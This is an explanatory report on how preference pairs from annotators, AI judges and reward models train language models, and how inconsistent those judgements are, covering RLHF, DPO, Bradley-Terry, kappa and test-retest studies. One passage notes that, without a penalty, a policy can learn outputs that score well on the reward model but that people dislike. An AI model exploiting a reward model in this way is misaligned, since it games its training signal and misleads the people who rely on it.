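# Inconsistent preference judgements by people, AI judges and reward models in language-model alignment

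## How a choice between two outputs becomes a training signal

Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text. This alone does not produce useful answers, so developers then adjust the model towards outputs that a judge prefers. They show the judge a prompt with two outputs and ask which is better. The judge may be a person (an annotator), another language model instructed to compare the two (an AI judge), or a reward model, which developers fit to earlier choices so that it can score any output. The prompt, the two outputs and the judge's choice make up a preference pair, and training can use tens of thousands of these pairs.

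People, AI judges and reward models contradict one another and themselves, partly through carelessness and partly because they are seldom told what "better" means. How these contradictions affect the finished model depends on how training turns each choice into a change in the model's behaviour.

### From one choice to a trained model

One prompt in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. The first output is a 356-word answer with a numbered list of factors, such as style. The second is 53 words long and starts by saying that it depends on the individual's preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair to illustrate disputes over how long an answer should be.

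Four annotators judged each pair in MultiPref. They could pick either output or call a tie, and if they picked one, they marked it as significantly or slightly better. Suppose three of the four pick the short necklace answer and one picks the long one. Developers commonly take the majority vote, which reduces the four judgements to a single label, "short answer preferred".

The label is then used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, because a ranking of four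 outputs contains six preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

The researchers fitted the reward model to these pairs. The model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, and fitting raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's. For the necklace pair, the 53-word answer's score would rise relative to that of the 356-word answer. Because the same network scores every output to every prompt, the adjustment can also raise the scores of short answers to other questions. Developers want this kind of carry-over because annotators will never see most of what the language model writes.

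The last step involves no annotators. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the policy moved away from the model that had been trained to imitate the contractors' examples. Without some such constraint, a policy can learn to produce outputs that score well on the reward model but that people would not like. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, but within a cycle the policy receives only the scores.

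The first step discarded the dissenting vote and the note on whether the preference was slight or significant. The reason for the choice was never recorded. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) make it their main complaint about feedback-based training that a bare choice does not show which principle the annotator put first when two principles conflicted.

Developers may replace the annotators with an AI judge, which costs less. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles and a language model compares outputs against them. As Buyl and colleagues point out, the model draws one principle for each comparison rather than weighing the whole list. The necklace label could therefore change depending on whether the model draws a principle that favours directness or one that favours thoroughness. The label is then used in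 training just as a human label would be.

The other change removes the reward model and the step of training it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. DPO does not change the labels, and Buyl and colleagues note that annotators still have latitude to decide what "better" means.

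### Why developers ask for comparisons

Asking annotators to score each output from one to ten would keep more information than asking which of two is better, but the main objection is that people score less consistently than they compare. One person's seven may be another's five, and the same person's standard can drift over an afternoon. A direct comparison avoids this problem. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people two clips of one or two seconds and asking which was better. They chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them.

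They also tested how comparisons affect learning, using the tasks' true rewards in place of human answers. On the robot tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The case for comparisons is therefore mostly that people find them easier than scores, with some support from the mathematics of fitting a reward model.

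A second argument is that judging takes less skill than writing. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that many people who could not write a good poem can tell which of two they like more. Developers can also collect comparisons where no single answer is correct, as with advice on necklaces. They need comparisons most in these cases, because a program cannot check the answer as it can check a sum.

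Some datasets still collect scores. HelpSteer2, the other dataset that Zhang and colleagues study, asked annotators to rate each output from one to five, and the researchers derived preferences from the gap between the two ratings. But according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs with one output marked as chosen and the other as rejected, whatever scale the annotators first used. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. Someone who slightly prefers the short necklace answer produces the same label as someone who strongly prefers it.

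### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit scores to choices, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability near 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this calculation to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

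Say the reward model gives the short necklace answer 2.0 and the long one 0.9. The difference is 1.1, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is 0.75. The model therefore predicts that a judge will pick the short answer three times in four. Fitting works backwards from the labels. For each pair, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, and it changes the network so as to make the total smaller. A label for the short answer would cost 0.29 here. A label for the long answer would cost 1.39, and would push the two scores towards each other with three times the force. (What the fitted scores settle on when labels keep contradicting each other needs a longer treatment.)

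The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so 12.0 and 10.9 fit the labels exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.9. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Doubling both scores would double the gap, which would raise the predicted probability from 0.75 to 0.90. Scores also cannot be compared across prompts. If the short necklace answer gets 2.0 and a recipe for refried beans gets 1.4, that does not show that the necklace answer is better, because no annotator chose between them.

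DPO depends on the same fact. Under the RLHF objective with its penalty, the best possible policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy, π_ref the model it started from, and β the weight of the penalty. The awkward term c(x) depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the score of one necklace answer from the score of the other and it cancels, which leaves an expression in the policy's own probabilities. Developers can put that expression straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and never build a reward model.

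The formula allows that a judge might choose either output when their scores are close, but it treats the choice as nearly certain when the scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

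A preference probability of 0.75 could describe one annotator who picks the short answer three times out of four, or a population in which three people in four always pick it and the fourth never does. Bradley-Terry represents both situations with the same number, so even a reward model that fits the labels perfectly can't be used to tell which one produced them.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

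Researchers use the word "inconsistency" for at least four different things, and each calls for its own test.

The same judge may choose differently when shown the same pair twice. An annotator who picks the short necklace answer on Monday may pick the long one on Thursday, even if nothing else has changed. An AI judge may switch its choice when the two outputs swap positions, a tendency known as position bias. Researchers have to ask the same judge about the same pair again to detect these inconsistencies, and most preference datasets contain few or no repeats.

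Judges may disagree with each other even when each is perfectly consistent. For example, one annotator can always choose the 53-word output while another always chooses the 356-word one. Researchers measure this disagreement far more often than inconsistency within a single judge, because it only requires two judges to label the same pair.

Choices can also be non-transitive, meaning that they don't form a single order. Imagine a third necklace answer of 150 words. An annotator prefers the 53-word answer to the 356-word one for its brevity, the 356-word one to the 150-word one for its examples, and the 150-word one to the 53-word one for its detail. No three scores can reproduce these choices, because the 53-word answer would need a higher score than itself. The annotator might well make the same choices next week, in which case repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. Majority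 votes can produce the same kind of cycle even when each member of the group ranks the answers consistently. Lambert doubts that human preferences meet any of the classical conditions for summing them up in one number, including transitivity, but he says so on a lecture slide, without measurements of how often they fail.

Finally, judges may apply different criteria. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, a second as emotionally supportive and a third as something the user can act on. Buyl and colleagues give a medical example, in which a user reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. Accuracy, referral to a doctor and keeping the user calm are all sensible aims, and the preferred reply depends on how an annotator ranks them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency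 checks alone cannot reveal such differences, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer every time.

The four can overlap. An annotator who prefers one answer for its brevity on Monday, then the other answer in the same pair for its thoroughness on Thursday, has both changed criteria and contradicted an earlier choice. A single figure for disagreement will usually combine several of the four.

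### Mistakes, tastes and questions with several right answers

When two judges disagree, sometimes one of them is wrong. For example, HelpSteer2 contains a question about an algorithm for finding generators of a multiplicative group, and one of the outputs recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who prefers that output for its correctness has made a mistake. Label noise, in the strict sense, means labels like this one, which differ from the correct answer under a stated standard.

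Other disagreements involve no mistake. MultiPref includes a request for a refried-beans recipe in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky", and two annotators can simply like different verses. Disagreements about values have higher stakes. Another user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government; one output refused and the other complied enthusiastically. Which is better depends on what a person thinks a language model should help with.

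In other cases, the prompt has more than one right answer. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one output, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed a command line and waited for input. Zhang and colleagues count both as valid readings of the task. Two annotators with identical tastes and values might still prefer different outputs because they guessed differently at what the user meant.

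The necklace pair is hard to place among these. It seems to reflect different tastes in length, and Zhang and colleagues classify it that way. But the user also did not say who the gift was for, so there is more than one sensible way to respond. And if the developer had told annotators to prefer any adequate answer of under 100 words, a vote for the long output would be an error. Whether a label counts as noise depends on the instructions, and an underspecified instruction such as "choose the more helpful output" permits both choices.

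Correcting or discarding a mistaken label improves the data, but discarding a label that reflects a minority taste only makes the data look more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues add that if annotators hold different values, developers might reasonably train models that suit different people, but if annotators only read the question differently, the question needs rewriting. They also suggest that an annotator may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it, a possibility the other explanations don't cover.

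### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency between two judges is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which they choose the same output. Ouyang and colleagues found a rate of about 73% among their annotators. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about half of the pairs, so 73% is less consistent than it may sound.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

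In the formula, p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each option. If both judges pick each option half the time, they agree by chance on each option with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so p_e is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With p_o at 0.73, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46, which means the judges' agreement is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

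Chance agreement rises when both judges lean the same way. If both picked the longer output 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 73 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.16. An agreement rate can therefore mislead badly when it is reported without how often each judge picks each option. Zhang and colleagues use a variant of kappa for graded answers, which weights disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale. On a five-step scale, "A much better" against "B much better" counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step. Values of this variant are not comparable with those of plain kappa on two-way choices.

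Neither measure has a natural target of 100%. If two judges behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and each independently picks the short necklace answer with probability 0.75, they will agree on that pair only 62.5% of the time (0.75² plus 0.25²), even though neither has made a mistake. They would almost always agree on pairs where one output is plainly worse. A dataset full of close pairs will therefore show low agreement even if its annotators are excellent, and a developer can raise the figure by choosing easier pairs.

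## How often judges agree, and why annotators differ

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 at first included only one combined label for each preference pair. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual votes, so anyone can now count how often annotators chose opposite outputs. The release has four votes on each MultiPref pair and three to five on each of about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including roughly 2,000 that were left out of the public version because the annotators disagreed too much.

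### Diverging pairs in two datasets

HelpSteer2's annotators rated each output separately, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and any larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred opposite outputs and at least one preference was significant. On the necklace question, one vote for "short, significantly better" and one for "long, slightly better" would make the pair diverging. Two slight preferences in opposite directions would not, nor would one significant preference and one tie.

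By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. Weighted kappa is low in both, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each output had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. These strong disagreements make up well over half of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, but little more than a quarter of those in MultiPref.

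The gap between the 39% and the 24% does not mean that MultiPref's annotators were worse. Extra votes make a split more likely. If each annotator has a 75% chance of picking the short necklace answer, three of them will be unanimous 44% of the time and four of them only 32%. The two datasets also drew on different people. MultiPref had 189 annotators from the recruitment site Prolific, who labelled about 225 pairs each on average, while HelpSteer2 had roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers from the company Scale AI, who labelled about 75 each. Rating two outputs in turn is also a different task from choosing between them.

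### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so each column of percentages adds up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server", answered with an introduction or with a command line |
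| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 words on gold and silver necklaces |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% | Two styles of Chinese hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat, explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation |
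| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet: one output rejects the idea, the other lists some |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | A garbled sum that one output declines to evaluate and the other attempts |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting a question that assumes Latinos are privileged |
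| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | 14% | 24% | The Sieve of Eratosthenes, offered for the wrong problem |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier studies had found that annotators as a group tend to prefer long outputs, but many individuals may still prefer shorter ones.

How often each reason for disagreement appears depends on the prompts as well as the annotators. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which contains many requests that a model might refuse. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) takes over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users share their conversations. This difference probably explains why disagreements over two kinds of refusal appear in a fifth of the diverging MultiPref pairs and in none of the HelpSteer2 ones.

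The last row covers errors in the outputs, which one annotator may overlook and another may notice but forgive. The taxonomy has no category for annotators' own errors, such as misreading the prompt or pressing the wrong button.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the disagreements themselves, working out the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs from each to see whether they would assign the same causes. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. So the coders often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. The samples are also small, and a frequency of 38% measured on 100 pairs has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

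Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts played a part in over 75% of cases. Their examples make it fairly clear that the outputs differed in these ways, but it is harder to show that the differences explain the votes. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or layout, so a coder looking for a reason can usually find one. A careless vote on a pair with one long and one short answer would look like a disagreement about length. The study coded only diverging pairs. If it had also coded pairs on which everyone agreed, it could have checked whether differences in length are less common there.

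### What an agreement rate can show

Careless annotators should agree with each other less often than careful ones, so the agreement rate might seem to offer a separate check. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each judge finds it with probability a, and that the judges make their errors independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

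The annotators who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time. If annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would be wrong on about 16% of pairs, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. This is lower than the 27% disagreement rate because two annotators disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

Suppose instead that the necklace question has no right answer. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer the short output, 40% prefer the long one, and nobody makes a labelling mistake. Two annotators picked at random will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. That is barely above the 50% expected from tossing coins, even though every label accurately records the annotator's preference.

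Agreement is calculated the same way for differences in taste as for mistakes, with the size of the majority in place of the accuracy. An 84 to 16 split in taste on every pair would therefore also give 73% agreement, as would a dataset in which everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and splits evenly on the other 54%. More training for annotators would reduce disagreement that comes from mistakes, but not disagreement that comes from taste, unless it taught annotators to put their own taste aside. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate which of these situations applies.

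Having more than two votes on a pair helps a little in telling errors from differences in taste. Four annotators who are each right 90% of the time will be unanimous on 66% of pairs, split three to one on most of the rest, and split two to two on only about 5% of all pairs. If tastes divided evenly, two-to-two splits would occur on 37.5% of pairs. But a question so hard that everyone guesses produces the same pattern of votes as one that divides people evenly by taste, and only asking the same person again could distinguish the two.

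Annotators with identical tastes and a 10% error rate would give at least one dissenting vote on 34% of pairs, not far from the 39% of MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverge. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which every preference was slight, and annotators could also call a tie. Still, a modest rate of independent mistakes could produce much of the divergence, so the claim that differences in taste cause most of it depends on the coding of examples.

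### How filtering raises agreement

Published datasets often have much higher kappas than 0.268 or 0.389, partly because developers filter the votes first. When Wang and colleagues began collecting HelpSteer2, the kappa for helpfulness ratings was 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after they and their vendor clarified the guidelines (for instance, on how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear), removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings out of as many as five. They then raised it to 0.791 by dropping the pairs on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. In all, the finished dataset excludes about half of the annotations.

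Clearer guidelines can make people agree more, but keeping only the closest votes raises measured agreement even when the guidelines have no effect. If five annotators each tossed a coin to judge a pair, at least three would give the same answer, so keeping the three votes that agree most would produce perfect agreement by chance. Ratings on a five-point scale leave more room for difference, but the filter still raises agreement. The published figures don't show how much of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from the guidelines and how much from discarding votes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators can differ because a question is subjective, so they probably removed some honest differences along with the mistakes.

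This accounts for part of the difference between their 0.791 and the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues report for the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded annotations. They also compared the gap between two ratings, which includes the noise in both.

The effect of filtering is clearer in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has a reported kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. Annotators chose a value from −3 (the first output is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and could not call a tie. The researchers recruited people with relevant degrees, programming experience or languages, which may well have raised agreement. They again kept the three closest votes, and they dropped a pair if those votes lay more than two steps apart. Votes of −1 and +1 are exactly two steps apart, so opposite votes survive this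 filter only when both preferences are slight.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested how well the surviving votes predict one another. They set aside one annotator's vote, kept the case if the remaining annotators all preferred the same output, and checked whether the vote they had set aside matched. It matched in 96% of cases where the others had only a slight preference on average, and in all 3,929 cases where their preference was stronger.

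The filter alone is enough to produce that perfect record. If one of the other annotators gave a 2 or a 3, an opposing vote would be at least three steps away, and the filter would have removed the pair. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their figures do not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. The same caution applies to the 0.890, which measures consistency only among the votes the researchers kept.

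### Agreement with AI judges and reward models

Many figures for AI judges and reward models come from comparing their judgements with human labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiles such figures from earlier studies in a table of "noise rates". Depending on the task, the rates run from 19% to 37% for people, from 15% to about 41% for AI judges and from 21% to about 37% for reward models.

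Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference. Their figure for people, however, seems to be the rate at which people disagree with each other. It comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support from language models, quotes that study's human agreement rates as about 63% with ties and 81% without. Subtracting these from 100 gives 37 and 19, the two ends of the range. Even if every pair had one right answer, 81% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about 11% of the time. If some of the disagreement came from differences in taste, the error rate would be lower. "Noise" is therefore a misleading name for at least this row of the table.

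Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared the preferences of trained in-house annotators, whom they call experts, with those of people hired from the general public on 209 pairs of outputs. Both groups could call a tie. They gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and chose opposite outputs on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an output and the other called a tie. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether the outputs differed enough to prefer one, which a forced choice would have hidden.

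Yan and colleagues then tested an AI judge, built mainly on GPT-4, on 85 pairs that they had picked mainly because the experts and the outside annotators disagreed. It matched the experts 64% of the time and the outside annotators 44% of the time. They present the 64% as a drop from the 70% agreement between the two human groups, but the 70% comes from a different sample. On these 85 pairs, the outside annotators could hardly have matched the experts often. The result suggests that GPT-4 was closer to the experts than to the outside annotators on contested pairs, but it can't show how often GPT-4 and the experts would agree on ordinary ones.

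Expertise and time do not remove disagreement either. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts from the relevant occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. A comparison took more than an hour on average, but the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A grading model that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time.

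In some studies, AI judges appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people choose the more persuasive of two arguments. People agreed with each other on 56% of pairs, while the AI judge matched their majority vote on 72%. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of dementia-care responses. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.52. The AI judge matched the majority label on 81.3% of the pairs.

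An annotator agrees more often with a majority than with another individual. If annotators are each right on 84% of pairs and make errors independently, two of them agree on 73% of pairs. A majority of three is right on 93%, because it is wrong only when at least two of them are. A fourth, equally accurate annotator would agree with that majority on 79% of pairs. The six-point increase comes entirely from comparing the annotator with a majority instead of one person.

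The effect is too small to explain the result in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. Agreement of 56% corresponds to annotators who are right 67% of the time, so such an annotator would match even a majority that was always right no more than 67% of the time. The AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time, which suggests that it predicted the group's choice somewhat better than a typical member could.

Other AI judges do much worse. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared several with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. Claude-4-Sonnet matched the experts' overall preference on 50% of samples, with a kappa of 0.08, about chance level. A majority vote of three AI judges reached 69%, give or take about nine points. The judges matched the experts on 78% to 84% of samples when asked whether an output addressed the requirements, but on only 50% to 66% when asked whether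 its execution was clear.

Judges also agree more often on easier pairs. *SABER-Math* (2026), a test of search in mathematics, compared an AI judge with people on which of two results was more relevant. They agreed on 78% of 200 pairs overall, and on 86% of the pairs whose results were at least 50 places apart in the final ranking.

Reward models fall in a similar range. The standard ones that Zhang and colleagues tested, which give each output a single score, matched 64% to 68% of individual annotators' labels. No reward model could do much better on pairs that annotators disagree on. If annotators split three to one, a model that always picks the majority's choice still disagrees with a quarter of the labels.

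AI judges often agree with each other more than they agree with people, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are accurate. *MindTailor* compared three AI judges (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air). Leaving out ties, any two of them agreed on between 82% and 91% of pairs. By the earlier formula, 91% agreement would mean that each judge was right 95% of the time. But the formula assumes, among other things, that the judges' errors are independent, and language models that learned from similar text may well share many errors. If two judges were wrong on the same 20% of pairs and right on the rest, they would always agree but be right only 80% of the time.

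*LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, supports this suspicion. It compared eight AI judges and found that adding judges does not necessarily add independent measurements. A majority vote of all eight matched human labels less well than one small model, Qwen3-8B, after it was trained on human preferences. If the eight had made independent errors at a modest rate, the vote should have cancelled most of them.

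People and AI judges come close to complete agreement when the question is factual. *MKA* (2026) had experts mark professional tasks against criteria such as a computed value within a stated tolerance or a required field in a document. The experts gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time. By the same measure of agreement, the experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time. About 70% of the verdicts in *MKA* were passes, so chance alone would have produced 57.6% agreement, but the AI judge's kappa, which corrects for chance, was still 0.911.

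In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked test material for a benchmark. On one question they agreed on 97.75% of the items, but both had accepted almost everything, and their kappa was −0.010. Their answers gave no evidence that they could pick out the same faulty items.

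## Whether one person gives the same answer twice

Survey researchers call asking the same person the same question twice a test-retest check. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers will pick the same one again a week later, while one who guessed has about an even chance of switching. Few preference datasets include such a check, so the evidence comes from small studies and from ratings that happen to be repeated.

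### Repeating the same choice

The most direct test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A language model had written both answers, but had access to facts about the participant for only one of them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better.

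The earlier formula for agreement between two judges also works for one person judging twice. If participants make their usual choice with the same probability each time, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 80%, so they go against their own usual preference one time in five. This estimate is rough because participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie, and because the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be chance.

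The researchers built a reward model from the strong preferences alone. It predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%. But a model's accuracy can exceed the retest rate, because a retest compares one unreliable choice with another. By the same formula, people who repeat themselves 74% of the time make their usual choice about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual choice would be right about 85% of the time.

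People can be more consistent when they judge how similar two texts are, which leaves less to decide than judging which is better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of outputs on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Out of 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. The average changes were 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21 points, so every changed rating must have moved by a single point.

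### Ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored outputs during conversations with language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful a prompt was, without seeing any output. Both datasets use a scale from 0 to 100, and neither experiment used pairwise choices. Someone might score the short necklace answer 80 and the long one 70 in the morning, then 60 and 50 in the afternoon. Both scores drop by 20 points, but the person still prefers the short answer. An unstable score is therefore weaker evidence of an inconsistent preference than a reversed choice is.

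To find similar prompts, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They took pairs of close prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the search matched prompts but not outputs, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical outputs. In the other 71, the annotator had scored different answers differently, as annotators should. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same thresholds: 55%, or 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933. That rate fits better with the study's median of 56% for individual annotators. The rate is nearly the same for loosely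 similar prompts as for identical ones, as one would expect if most of the gaps came from differences between the outputs.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. Annotators gave them average scores of 28 and 51, and a gap like that is not an inconsistency.

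### Exact repeats and four explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues selected PRISM pairs whose scores were at least 15 points apart. Their strictest test kept only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, output and model were all the same. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello", a simple offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions. Because the selection excluded repeats scored less than 15 points apart, these pairs show that large contradictions happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

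The researchers sorted them into four categories drawn from older work on surveys and decisions. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, in which the annotator has no real opinion and answers because the task requires it. The "Hello" scores are in this category. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time.

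Another 14 were constructed preferences. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no stored preference and, when asked, build one from whatever considerations come to mind. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

Four cases were measurement artifacts, in which the annotator seemed to have misread the output or misused the scale. In one, the model had only repeated the prompt, and the annotator scored this 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. In the last case, the annotator had a real but unsettled preference, and scored a model's agreement with a political statement about insurrection at 63 and 85.

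The categories matter because Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each one differently. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, repair the task where it causes artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. But it is hard to tell from the scores which category a case belongs to. The researchers put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk in the non-attitude category, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern, which they take as support for their scheme, follows at least partly from their method, because they judged from the content whether a real preference was plausible. The annotator who scored "Hello" at 10 and 100 may have had no opinion, slipped with the scale, or reacted to the rest of the conversation, which the matching did not cover. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge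 that their labels are interpretations.

### Changes of wording

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs contain much the same request worded in two ways, so a consistent judge of harm should give both versions similar scores.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Annotators whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
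| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, annotators' two scores differed by no more than 15 points 71% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

On the reactor request, the average fell by 15 points, so the wording pushed many annotators in the same direction. They may not have considered the two versions equivalent, since the first is about ignoring alarms and the second is about maximizing power output. A single researcher had decided that they were equivalent. On the app request, the average barely moved, although more than a fifth of annotators shifted by over 30 points. Their changes must have largely cancelled out, which looks more like unstable individual judgement than a shared reaction to the wording.

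A few annotators also rated the more harmful of two prompts lower. In the four pairs that differ in harm, the less harmful prompt scored more than 15 points higher in 8% of observations.

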